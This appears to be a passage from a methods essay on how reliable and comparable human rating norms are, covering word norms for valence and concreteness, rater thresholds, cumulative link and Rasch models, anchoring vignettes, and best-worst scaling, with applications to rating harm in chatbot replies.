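A 2013 study that collected norms for 4,300 Dutch words directly tested agreement between sites. The researchers recruited 224 students in four samples, from Ghent and Leuven in Belgium and from Rotterdam and Leiden-Amsterdam in the Netherlands. They chose students because most experiments that would use the norms also test students. Each student rated all the words on one quality in a spreadsheet and returned it after about two weeks. Each sample supplied eight women and eight men to rate valence, and the same numbers for arousal and for dominance.

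Unlike the American raters, the Dutch speakers had a label for every point on a 7-point scale. They also had example words as anchors: 1 for "atom bomb", 2 for "sprouts", 6 for "relaxing" and 7 for "fantastic". They answered a different question too, rating whether the word refers to something pleasant rather than how they felt while reading it.

Split-half reliability within each sample ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. The researchers adjusted these figures with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which estimates the reliability of a full sample from the correlation r between its halves. For example, a correlation of 0.70 between two groups of eight becomes 0.82 for all sixteen. Correlations between the samples were also at least 0.82, so students in different cities agreed on the order of the words about as well as students at the same university. The researchers concluded that the averages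 hold across the Dutch-speaking area. Correlations alone don't quite establish this, since a constant difference between cities doesn't affect them. The test was also fairly easy, because students from neighbouring countries rated words common in both.

The Glasgow Norms allow a comparison between more distant groups. Scott and colleagues recruited 829 people around the University of Glasgow, who were about 22 years old on average and 72% women. Their valence ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of the American crowd workers across 4,073 shared words, but the correlations for arousal and dominance were only 0.62 and 0.69. The team also included 55 words in both of its word sets. The correlations between the two sets of average ratings for these words ranged from 0.88 for dominance to 0.97 for valence, so having too few raters probably doesn't explain the low arousal correlation alone. The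 rater pools, the instructions, or both could have contributed.

The Glasgow team also found that an ambiguous word may need a separate rating for each meaning. Someone who sees "shell" may think of the beach or of artillery. The team had some people rate ambiguous words alone and others rate them with a clarification, such as "solution (answer)" or "solution (chemical)". The ratings of the word alone did not always match those of its most common meaning.

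Brysbaert and colleagues thought that earlier raters of word concreteness had paid too much attention to what they could see. They wrote new instructions that stressed all five senses and physical actions, yet their ratings still correlated at 0.92 with the older ones. Raters gave "deafening" an average of 1.41 out of 5 and "noisy" 1.69, although people experience both directly through hearing. The ratings reproduced very well, but they did not measure concreteness as the researchers had defined it. A laboratory that rewrites its definition of harm should probably check that raters' scores change as well.

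### What a reliability figure describes

The reliabilities so far are for averages over many raters. *Reliability of the sliding scale for collecting affective responses to words* (Imbault, Shore and Kuperman, 2018) examines how consistent individual raters are. In the task, a word appears at one end of a line on a screen, and the rater moves a small figure representing them towards or away from it. The distance, from 1 to 600 pixels, measures valence.

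For each rater, they calculated how steeply distance changed with the valence of the words in the 2013 norms. A rater who stays close to pleasant words and far from unpleasant ones has a steep slope. The researchers then calculated each rater's slope in two random sets of 100 words and correlated the slopes across raters. In five experiments, the correlation ranged from 0.868 to 0.931. When 52 students rated the same 125 words twice within an hour, their slopes correlated at 0.804. For 36 students who rated 250 words a week apart, the correlation was 0.754.

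A rater with a stable slope can still respond differently to a particular word the second time. The researchers also correlated, for each word, the distances that raters chose on the two occasions. The average correlation was 0.603 within a session and 0.436 after a week.

| What is repeated | What is correlated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, other half of the raters | Average valence of each word | 0.914 |
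| Same words, another laboratory | Average valence of each word | 0.93 to 0.95 |
| Other words, same rater and session | Rater's slope | 0.868 to 0.931 |
| Same words, same rater and session | Rater's slope | 0.804 |
| Same words, same rater, a week later | Rater's slope | 0.754 |
| One word, same rater and session | Distance from that word | 0.603 |
| One word, same rater, a week later | Distance from that word | 0.436 |

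If the additive model holds, the single-word figures imply that about 60% of the variation between raters on a typical word persists for an hour and about 44% for a week. More than half of the disagreement would then be temporary, so one person's score for a word would be a poor guide to their score a week later.

Readers can therefore conclude little from a reliability of 0.9 until they know what the researchers repeated and what they correlated. Someone choosing words for an experiment needs to know the stability of word averages, while someone studying whether shy people keep their distance from everything needs to know the stability of raters.

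### What made the norms reusable

Laboratories could build on one another's norms partly because they rated the same words. But when Brysbaert and colleagues compared a large list of English dictionary words with another team's list of the 10,000 most frequent entries in four collections of text, only half of the entries overlapped. The other team's list contained items such as "b-day", "#music" and the Dutch word for "he". To give future studies a common starting point, Brysbaert's team had people rate about 63,000 words and expressions and kept those that at least 85% of raters knew.

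The scale also has to stay the same. The 2013 norms kept ANEW's 9-point scale and most of its wording, so a researcher can reasonably compare a new word such as "murder", at 1.48 for valence, with "jail" at 1.91 in ANEW. She can't simply combine concreteness ratings from the 1982 and 2014 norms, because the 1982 scale ends at 7 and the 2014 scale ends at 5.

Users rely on the scores of individual words, so each word needs enough raters. If valence ratings have a standard deviation of 1.68, the average of 20 ratings has a standard error of about 0.38 points. With three raters, the most common number in recent evaluations of AI-written text, the standard error would be 0.97. Three raters may be enough to compare two systems over hundreds of items, but their average is too imprecise to publish as the score of a single item.

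Most of these teams released their data. *English Words Concreteness Rating*, a copy of the 2014 file on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, offers the ratings for training and evaluating machine learning models. Its entry for "frozen" gives an average of 4.34, a standard deviation of 1.2 and 29 raters, all of whom knew the word. The Florida group is more restrictive with its pictures, giving them to academic researchers on request. Researchers typically keep the pictures out of publications so that they stay new to future raters. In 2016, a group at Harvard published an alternative set of 900 public-domain images. Anyone can use these, but future raters are also more likely to have seen them.

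## Do raters mean the same thing by the same point on a scale?

Norms fix the numbers that raters can choose from, but each rater still has to decide how much harm a 3 stands for. In threshold models of this step, a rater reads a reply and perceives some degree of harm, which can fall anywhere on a continuous line. Her private thresholds divide the line into regions, one for each point on the scale, and she answers with the number of the region where the perceived harm falls.

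Suppose that felt harm runs from 0 to 10 and two raters have these thresholds:

| | Between 1 and 2 | Between 2 and 3 | Between 3 and 4 | Between 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Second rater | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Both raters read the antidepressant reply and feel a harm of 6. The first answers 3, which for that rater covers harms from 4 to 7, while the second answers 4, which for her covers harms from 5 to 8. Raters can also give the same answer when they feel different levels of harm. If the second rater had felt a harm of only 4, she would have answered 3, the same as the first rater, who felt a harm of 6.

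Ratings alone can't show whether raters differ in their thresholds or in how much harm they perceive. Lowering all of a rater's thresholds by one unit has the same effect on their ratings as increasing the harm they perceive in every reply by one unit. Researchers need an experiment or an extra assumption to tell the two apart.

### Why the same item gets different numbers

Some raters score higher than others. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored the same 148 proposal submissions from teams. One rater's scores averaged 3.05 and another's 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, which is sensitive to such differences, was close to zero, yet the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Subtracting each rater's average would remove the difference in severity, but not a difference in how widely raters spread their scores.

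The labels on a scale, including the numbers, also affect how people answer. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose one of the lowest six, compared with only 13% when the points ran from −5 to 5. People seem to have read 0 as a lack of success and −5 as outright failure.

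Translation can cause similar shifts even when it is accurate. Bert Weijters, Maggie Geuens and Hans Baumgartner found in 2013 that people chose an answer more often when its label was a phrase common in everyday speech. In a 2006 study of students in 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found that questionnaires in English drew more answers near the middle of the scale than questionnaires in the students' own languages. Raters in different countries could therefore score a reply differently even if they all had the same opinion of it.

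A rater's answer also depends on the other items she sees. In a 1968 experiment by Allen Parducci, students rated how wrong various acts were, such as pocketing a tip left for a waitress. They judged the same acts more leniently when the rest of the list was mostly terrible acts than when it was mostly mild ones.

David Levari and colleagues showed in 2018 that people's standards can shift gradually as the mix of items they judge changes. They asked people to pick out threatening faces. As such faces became rarer, people began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless. The same thing happened with unethical research proposals. Ratings of AI outputs seem especially exposed to this effect. As developers make their models safer, raters will see fewer harmful replies and may start to score mild ones as more harmful. Elangovan and colleagues recommend shuffling the order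 of items because people rely too heavily on what they see first, but shuffling doesn't change the overall proportion of harmful replies.

Presentation can also change scores. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected new ratings of chatbot replies from PRISM, a dataset in which people had scored replies in their own conversations on a scale up to 100. New raters who read the replies scored them within half a point of the original average, while those who listened scored them about 7 points higher. The higher scores could mean either that listeners liked the replies better or that they applied lower standards to speech.

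Raters may use the extra points on a 0 to 100 scale inconsistently. In 2000, Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant on scales with between 2 and 101 points, then rate it again later. People repeated their answers most consistently on scales with about 7 to 10 points, and consistency tended to fall on longer scales. A longer scale also has more thresholds for raters to disagree about, and many people probably simplify it by answering in multiples of 5 or 10.

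### Disagreement in the middle of the scale

Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, argues that a word with an average concreteness of 3 out of 5 is usually one that people disagree about, rather than one they agree is moderately concrete. If half the raters answer 1 and half answer 5, the average is 3 although nobody chose 3, and the standard deviation is 2. Pollock plotted the averages and standard deviations of all 14,592 nouns in the norms of Brysbaert and colleagues. Only a handful of words with an average near 3 had a standard deviation even slightly below 1.

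Pollock also doubts that the raters who do answer 3 mean the same thing by it. One rater may have seen and heard what the word names but never touched it. Another may be averaging two meanings of a word like "deed", which can be a legal document or an action. A third may associate the word with the senses only some of the time.

This affected research that used the norms. Pollock checked the words from 12 published experiments comparing concrete words with abstract ones. For 11 of them, raters had largely agreed about the concrete words but not about the abstract ones, whose ratings had an average standard deviation above 1. The differences found in the experiments might therefore be due to disagreement about the words' ratings rather than to their abstractness.

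Pollock then ran three memory experiments with concrete and abstract words that had similar standard deviations. In the first, people recalled 58% of the concrete words and 56% of the abstract ones, a difference that was not significant. The second also found no advantage for concrete words, but people remembered so few words that the experiment could easily have missed an advantage. In the third, which also matched the words for emotional intensity, people remembered concrete words better. Pollock concludes that the problem is real but does not invalidate research on concreteness.

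The average also hides what kind of disagreement there was. Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, examined the individual ratings of the 500 nouns with averages closest to 3. These three words have almost the same average:

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| definition | 32% | 11% | 14% | 11% | 32% | 3.00 |
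| discussion | 15% | 7% | 48% | 15% | 15% | 3.08 |
| hour | 23% | 7% | 23% | 30% | 17% | 3.11 |

A clustering algorithm sorted the nouns into three groups with different patterns of ratings. Raters tended to choose the extremes for nouns in the first group, and most often chose 3 for those in the second and 4 for those in the third. Even in the second group, only 32% of raters chose 3.

I would not put much weight on the three groups themselves. The algorithm returns as many groups as researchers request. With only about 25 ratings per word, a share of 20% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The groups' average shares differ by 13 points at most, so the groups may partly reflect chance variation.

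Differences in severity between raters don't seem to explain the split on their own. In *A new statistical model for analyzing rating scale data*, Munoz-Rubke, Kafadar and James (2017) had 80 people rate nouns and verbs on four scales. They adjusted for people who score everything high by using median polish, which repeatedly subtracts the median for each word and each rater. Nouns still fell into separate clusters on the concreteness scale, while verbs formed a continuum. On a scale about physical action, both formed a continuum. But median polish treats the steps between the numbers as equal, and the main reply to Pollock is that they aren't.

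Ratings of harm could hide the same split. A developer would probably want to treat a reply that most people find mildly harmful differently from one that some find dangerous and others harmless.

### Treating ratings as ordered categories

Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, argue that Pollock's pattern can arise without any split between raters. Suppose that people's feelings about how concrete "definition" is follow a single bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that everyone's thresholds are at −0.5, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.5. The regions for 2, 3 and 4 are then very narrow, and the model predicts these answers:

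| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from one bell curve | 31% | 13% | 12% | 13% | 31% |
| Actual ratings of "definition" | 32% | 11% | 14% | 11% | 32% |

The raters' feelings are most common in the middle, but their ratings look as if they come from two opposing camps. Two real camps could produce the same percentages, so we can't tell from the ratings of one word whether raters are split.

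Taylor and colleagues cite a test in which Ian Neath and Aimée Surprenant found that concreteness had a similar effect on recall whether or not raters had agreed about the words. This is evidence against the view that averages near 3 are meaningless, because meaningless averages should predict memory badly.

The model that Taylor and colleagues recommend estimates the thresholds from the data. It has the form

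P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(threshold k − item effect − rater effect)

where threshold k separates the answers k and k + 1, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The model is "cumulative" because it predicts the chance of a rating of k or lower. Φ is the "link" between the continuous line and the answers. "Mixed effects" means that each item and each rater has its own deviation from the overall average, as in the additive model, but here the deviations are on the line of feelings rather than in rating points. The item effects serve as the norms.

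Taylor and colleagues applied an extended version of the model to 81,199 ratings of how similar pairs of letters look, from 1 ("not at all similar") to 7 ("very similar"). They estimated the thresholds at 0.02, 0.84, 1.53, 2.08, 2.87 and 4.33, so the region for an answer of 6 is 1.46 units wide and the region for 4 is 0.55. If a pair's position on the line rises from 1.5 to 2.5, its average rating from typical raters rises by about 1.3 points. A rise from 3.5 to 4.5 adds about 0.7 points. Someone who compared raw averages would therefore underestimate differences between very similar pairs.

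They also split the ratings randomly into two halves 100 times and calculated separate norms from each half. The model's norms were more consistent between halves than raw averages over most of the scale, except at the bottom, where nearly everyone had answered 1. Raw averages look very stable there, but only because they can't distinguish between pairs that all get a 1. The model's estimates for such pairs are very uncertain.

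In simulations, the team generated feelings about 100 items and turned them into answers using five different sets of thresholds. Raw averages distorted the distances between items whenever the thresholds were unevenly spaced, while the model's estimates stayed close to the true values. This held even when feelings didn't follow a bell curve. But the raters in each simulation all shared one set of thresholds, as the basic model assumes.

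That assumption is the main limitation for laboratories with different raters. The rater effect moves all of a person's thresholds up or down together. Like the additive model, it can therefore correct for someone who scores everything high but not for someone who avoids 1 and 5. Taylor and colleagues suggest considering separate thresholds for each rater, but they didn't test how well this works. The concreteness norms had 4,237 raters, so separate thresholds on a 5-point scale would require estimating nearly 17,000 more values, with a few hundred ratings or fewer from each person.

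The extended model also estimates how widely feelings about each item vary, which helps with words that people really disagree about. In the Glasgow Norms, "bridegroom" and "name" both have average gender ratings near the neutral midpoint. People agree that "name" is neutral, but some seem to rate "bridegroom" as very male and others as very female, perhaps because the word contains "bride". A wide spread would show that "bridegroom" needs a closer look, but a single bell curve can't represent two opposing groups of raters. Users need the individual ratings to see this split, and Taylor and colleagues ask researchers to publish them along with the averages.

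Raw averages are usually good enough for ranking items. The model doesn't make scores from different studies comparable, because it sets the overall average to zero in each one. A moderately harmful reply would therefore get a low harm score in a laboratory that mostly rates dangerous replies. Researchers can convert scores between studies only if the studies share some items.

Some norming teams have adopted the method. *CzeLex*, a set of norms for 9,601 Czech words, includes both estimates from these models and raw averages. In the conference talk *How to (Better) Norm Word Ratings*, Taylor reported that the models' estimates also explain more of the variation in related measures than raw averages do.

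### When can researchers compare two groups' averages?

A rating scale has measurement invariance across two groups if people who find a reply equally harmful are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers need this before they can interpret a difference between, say, nurses' and crowd workers' average ratings as a difference in how harmful the two groups find the replies.

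Psychologists usually test invariance between two groups in steps. They first check whether ratings follow the underlying feeling equally closely in both groups, which is enough for comparing correlations. To compare averages, they also need the thresholds to match. At each step, they fit one model in which the groups share the values being tested and another in which each group has its own. If the second model fits clearly better, the scale probably works differently in the two groups.

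The test can miss a difference that is the same size at every threshold. If nurses' thresholds are all half a unit lower than crowd workers', a model with shared thresholds will fit the data just as well by estimating that nurses perceive half a unit more harm. Researchers can only tell these two explanations apart by assuming that both groups perceive the same harm in at least some of the items. The assumption is easier to defend if nurses score medical replies higher than crowd workers do but give similar scores to insults and bad legal advice.

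In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared nine language models with human raters on social media comments rated for hate speech. The models differed from people in severity, in how they used the scale, and in how individual questions related to the overall measure. A model and a person who give a comment the same score may therefore not be reporting the same degree of hatefulness.

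### Example anchors

Laboratories can try to align raters' thresholds by showing them example items with the intended scores. The Dutch word norms did this with "atom bomb" and "fantastic", and *PluriHarms* does it for harm. If raters know that a rude joke counts as a 2 and instructions for making a poison count as a 5, they are less likely to invent their own standards.

The best evidence comes from job appraisals, where supervisors often train before they rate their staff. In frame-of-reference training, raters score example performances and then learn the intended scores and the reasons for them. David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis found that this improved rating accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. A 2012 update by Sylvia Roch and colleagues put the improvement at 0.50. Accuracy here means closeness to experts' scores, so raters had learned to apply the experts' standard.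 Training doesn't always work this well. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had trained together and still disagreed.

Anchors also fail if raters don't see the examples as the researchers intended. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested this with language models as judges, using answers known to be correct or wrong to define the ends of a 5-point scale. The judges gave the correct answers an average of 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. When they could also see the right answer to each question, the averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60. Human raters may similarly misjudge an example of dangerous medical advice if they don't know why it is dangerous.

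Examples can't cover every kind of item. A rater who has learned that a poison recipe is a 5 still has to decide how a racist insult compares with it.

### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can ask raters to score short descriptions of imaginary cases, called anchoring vignettes, without telling them what scores to give. They then use those scores to correct the raters' other ratings. Gary King and colleagues (2004) introduced this method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*.

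King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. People in China reported having more say, which was surprising because Mexico had competitive national elections and China didn't. The respondents also rated imaginary people with different amounts of political influence. Chinese respondents gave these imaginary people higher scores than Mexican respondents did, and when the researchers adjusted for this, people in Mexico came out as having more say.

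To apply the method to harm, a laboratory could write one vignette in which a chatbot recommends a useless herbal remedy for a cold, and another in which it tells someone with diabetes to stop taking insulin. Two raters score both vignettes and the antidepressant reply:

| | Herbal remedy | Insulin | Antidepressant reply | Position of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2 | 4 | 3 | between the vignettes |
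| Second rater | 3 | 5 | 4 | between the vignettes |

The raters gave the reply different scores, but both consider it worse than the herbal remedy and better than the advice about insulin. With two vignettes, researchers recode each rating as one of five positions: below the milder vignette (1), equal to it (2), between the two (3), equal to the more severe one (4), or above it (5). Both raters' scores for the reply become 3.

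Recoding loses some information, because all replies between the two vignettes get the same score. More vignettes would give a finer scale but take raters more time. Some answers are also ambiguous. If a rater gives both vignettes and the reply a 4, the reply could belong in position 2, 3 or 4. King and colleagues also developed a statistical model that uses the vignettes to estimate how thresholds vary with characteristics such as age and country.

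The method depends on two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that each rater uses the same thresholds for the vignettes as for everything else. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all raters see a given vignette as describing the same degree of harm, apart from random error.

Studies of health surveys give some reason to doubt both assumptions. In *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues used data on older people in England who had rated vignettes and their own memory and mobility, and whose abilities had also been measured objectively. They rejected vignette equivalence and response consistency for both abilities, although a weaker test of response consistency did not reject it for memory. Arthur van Soest and colleagues found more encouraging results among students in Ireland. When they used vignettes to correct the students'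 ratings of how heavily they drank, the ratings moved closer to the amounts the students said they drank.

Response consistency seems easier to achieve with AI outputs than in these surveys. People may judge themselves and strangers by different standards, but a rater can score chatbot replies and vignettes in the same format without knowing which is which. Vignette equivalence is harder to defend. A rater whose sister has diabetes may find the advice about insulin far more harmful than other raters do. If she gives it a 5 for that reason, researchers who use that vignette to correct her scores will conclude that she is severe in general and will place her other ratings too low.

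The second rater in the table might actually find all three replies more harmful than the first rater does, and the recoding would then remove a real difference. That is acceptable if a laboratory only wants to know how replies compare with one another, but not if it wants to know how harmful people find them.

### Many-facet Rasch models

Many-facet Rasch models estimate each rater's severity from their ordinary ratings, without any vignettes. They take their name from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, who developed a model for test questions, and a "facet" is anything that affects the score, such as the rater. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to ratings of summaries on several qualities, from 1 to 5:

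log(chance of c + 1 ÷ chance of c) = summary quality − rater severity − severity of the dimension − threshold c

The dimension is the quality being rated, such as fluency, and its severity is how hard it is to score high on it. Suppose that a summary has a quality of 1, the dimension's severity is 0, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so she is about 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5 it is 0, and she is equally likely to give either. (On a harm scale, where strict raters give higher scores, the severity would be added instead.)

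The model is very similar to the one Taylor and colleagues recommend, but researchers use it more to study the raters and correct for their severity. The correction is most useful when different people rate different items. If every rater scores every item, differences in severity affect all the averages equally, so correcting for them doesn't change how the items compare. This was the case in *Too Late to Prune*, where the correction left the team scores unchanged.

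Companies that monitor AI systems often divide the work between reviewers, so differences in how severely reviewers score can distort the results. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyses reviewers' scores for recordings of an AI agent, collected in fortnightly batches. Batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variance in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. If scores rose because the reviewers had changed, a company could easily conclude that the agent had improved.

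The reviewers in this study differed in severity when a question required a judgement of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all when it concerned an event, such as whether the video froze. A single correction per reviewer would therefore change some scores that needed no correction and undercorrect others. Questions about harm are mostly questions of degree, so we should expect differences in severity to affect their ratings.

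*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists other assumptions that can fail. Standard versions of the model assume that all raters are equally consistent, that each rater's severity stays constant, and that a rating doesn't depend on the items that came before it. Parducci's and Levari's experiments are evidence against the last assumption. Newer versions relax some of these assumptions, but they estimate more values and so need more ratings per rater.

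Researchers have begun to apply these methods to human ratings of AI outputs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, cites a 2026 paper by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish on correcting human labels with item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's. Anchoring vignettes seem to be much rarer, perhaps because laboratories have to write and test them before using them.

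A Rasch model can compare two raters' severity only if they have rated some of the same items or are linked through other raters who share items with them. If one reviewer scores all of January's recordings and another scores all of February's, nobody can tell whether lower scores in February mean that the second reviewer is stricter or that the agent got worse. *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends sending part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer on every batch. Its analysis assumes that a reviewer is equally severe in every batch, which a company could check by slipping a few old recordings into each new batch.

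## Do comparisons between outputs reproduce better than ratings?

Laboratories can ask raters which of two replies is more harmful instead of asking them to score each one. A rater who tends to score high and one who tends to score low can then give the same answer.

In the additive model, a rater's severity shifts her scores for both replies by the same amount, so it cancels out when she compares them. Avoiding 1 and 5 doesn't matter either, because it leaves the order of the replies unchanged. But comparison doesn't remove rater-by-item interactions, so someone who has gone through withdrawal may still call the antidepressant reply worse than an insult.

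The evidence is mixed on whether raters agree more when they compare two replies than when they score each one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats the common claim that they often do, because comparing is simpler.

### How best-worst scaling works

Comparing every pair among 50 replies takes 1,225 comparisons. Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in 1991, needs far fewer trials. Raters usually see four items at a time and pick the two extremes, such as the most and least harmful. If a rater picks A as the most harmful and D as the least, researchers know the order of every pair except B and C. Burton, Burton and colleagues were able to score 50 items with 50 such trials in *Best-Worst Scaling Improves Measurement of First Impressions* (2019).

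*You are an expert annotator* (2024), a study of emotion ratings, gives the usual formula for an item's score:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ appearances

When raters judge harm, "best" means most harmful. Suppose a rater ranks a laboratory's five replies in the order below. The replies can form five different sets of four, and each reply appears in four of those sets.

| Reply | Times most harmful | Times least harmful | Score |
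|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to stop taking insulin | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Antidepressant reply | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Rude joke | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Herbal remedy for a cold | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Pasta recipe | 0 | 4 | −1.00 |

The rater picks the antidepressant reply as the most harmful only when the set doesn't include the insulin advice. She would give the same answers whether she found that advice slightly worse or far worse, so her scores rank the replies but don't measure how much worse one is than another. With many raters, two replies get similar scores if they often disagree about which is worse.

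### Comparisons and ratings of the same words

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, collected both ratings and comparisons for 3,207 English words and short phrases. American crowd workers rated how positive each term was from −4 to 4, with 20 ratings per term. Workers also picked the most and least positive terms from sets of four. There were twice as many sets as terms, and ten workers judged each set, so the comparisons also came to 20 answers per term.

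The split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling also reached 0.95 with only 30% as many answers. The difference was much larger for phrases that raters found hard to score:

| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Ratings | Ratings, if there were four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Phrases with a negative word | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
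| Positive phrases with a negative word, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The last column is a rough estimate from the Spearman–Brown formula. The estimate matters because each best-worst answer covers four terms, so raters saw every term 80 times in the best-worst format and only 20 times in the rating format. If both formats had shown each term equally often, most of the best-worst format's advantage would probably have disappeared, except for phrases like "nothing wrong".

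Judging four items together takes little more time than rating one when the items are single words. *When is best-worst best?* (Hollis and Westbury, 2018) reports that crowd workers took about 3 seconds to judge a set of four words, compared with 2.4 seconds to rate one word for Warriner and colleagues. But AI replies can run to several paragraphs. Reading four takes about four times as long as reading one, and a rater may forget the first before finishing the last. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure mental effort.

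Their split-half figures may also overstate how reliable best-worst scaling is, because both halves of the raters judged the same sets of four. If a mildly positive word happened to appear mostly with very positive ones, its score would be too low in both halves, and the error wouldn't lower the correlation between them.

Hollis and Westbury avoided this problem by collecting best-worst norms for 1,040 words and testing how well they predicted the time people need to recognise each word. The new norms for the age at which people learn a word correlated with recognition times at 0.66, compared with 0.59 for older norms in which raters had estimated an age. Best-worst norms for arousal also predicted recognition times better than ratings did, but this advantage disappeared after adjusting for other properties of the words. For valence and concreteness, the two formats did about equally well.

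Which format gave better valence norms also depended on the number of judgements. Best-worst scaling was better with up to four trials per word, there was no difference with eight, and the rating scale was better with sixteen. For the other three qualities, the formats seemed to plateau at different levels. More data would not remove such a gap, so Hollis and Westbury suspect that the formats measure partly different things. This doesn't seem to happen everywhere, since group scores for first impressions of faces correlated almost perfectly between the two formats in the study by Burton and colleagues.

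### The NRC lexicon

The largest set of word norms built from comparisons comes from the National Research Council Canada. For *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (2018), Saif Mohammad had people judge 20,007 words. Each word appeared in eight sets of four, and at least six people judged each set.

The resulting scores were more reliable than those of Warriner and colleagues. *Ousiometrics*, a study of the main dimensions of word meaning, attributes the improvement to best-worst scaling. But when Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, added about 35,000 words and phrases, he used a 7-point rating scale, and reliability rose further:

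| | Warriner and colleagues, 2013 | NRC, 2018 | NRC additions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 to 9 | best and worst of four | −3 to 3 |
| Judgements per word | 18 to 30 for most | 48 | about 8 |
| Valence | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Arousal | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Dominance | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

(The 2018 paper gives 0.91 for dominance in its introduction and 0.90 in its detailed results.)

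High reliability therefore doesn't require comparison. Part of the gain in 2018 probably came from showing each word more often. Twice as many ratings would have raised the reliability of Warriner and colleagues' data to about 0.82 for arousal and 0.87 for dominance.

Mohammad's 2025 instructions may explain much of the rest. Warriner's raters reported how a word made them feel, while Mohammad's reported what feelings people often associate with it and were told to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with. Every point on Mohammad's scale had a label. Raters also answered control questions with answers fixed in advance, and on some of these they were corrected immediately if they were wrong. Mohammad excluded everyone who got more than 20% of the control questions wrong.

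All of this pushes raters towards a shared answer. If the 2025 figures are unadjusted, two groups of four raters can correlate at 0.99 only if single raters correlate at about 0.96. The single-rater correlation for Warriner's valence ratings is about 0.5. People are unlikely to share feelings as closely as 0.96, but they could easily make the same guess about what most people think. A laboratory could make harm ratings more reliable in the same way, but its norms would then measure what raters expect others to find harmful.

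The norms were also not interchangeable, despite their high reliability. The NRC scores from 2018 correlated with Warriner's at 0.81 for valence, 0.62 for arousal and only 0.33 for dominance. Mohammad suspects that Warriner's raters confused dominance with pleasantness, since their dominance and valence scores correlated at 0.72. The questions also differed, because Warriner's raters said how much in control they felt, while Mohammad's picked the word most associated with qualities such as power and influence.

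The current NRC list combines the best-worst scores with the newer averages, all on a scale from −1 to 1. A word at 0.5 in the older part was usually ranked above the words shown with it, while a word at 0.5 in the newer part has an average rating between "slightly" and "moderately" positive. Researchers who choose words from both parts therefore can't assume that two words with the same score are equally positive.

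### A comparison study that two laboratories repeated

Comparison experiments reproduced unevenly in the 2025 ReproNLP results, and so did a 2021 study by Ratish Puduppully and Mirella Lapata. The study compared human-written basketball reports with reports from four programs, one of which filled facts into fixed templates. It used best-worst scores, but raters saw only two reports at a time and chose the better one for grammar, coherence or lack of repetition.

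Van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2023), in *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?*, repeated the study in Tilburg, and Arvan and Parde (2023), in *Human Evaluation Reproduction Report for Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, repeated it in Chicago. Each team collected 1,800 judgements. These are the scores, multiplied by 100:

| | Original | Tilburg | Chicago |
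|---|---|---|---|
| Template program, grammar | −61.7 | 17.1 | −23.3 |
| Template program, coherence | −52.9 | 25.4 | −20.0 |
| Template program, lack of repetition | −36.7 | 43.8 | −5.8 |
| Human writers, grammar | 38.3 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| Human writers, coherence | 46.3 | −0.4 | 12.5 |
| Human writers, lack of repetition | 30.8 | −1.7 | 5.8 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 | 0.04 to 0.20 | −0.01 |

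The template program came last on all three qualities in the original study and first on all three in Tilburg. In Chicago it came last again, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the original scores. But the differences were less than half as large, and raters agreed no more than they would by chance.

The Chicago result is also less independent than it looks. Both teams followed the original study's checks and barred workers from further tasks if they found a template report more coherent than a human one, which removes people for disagreeing with the original result. Chicago ran its study second and also barred the workers Tilburg had excluded.

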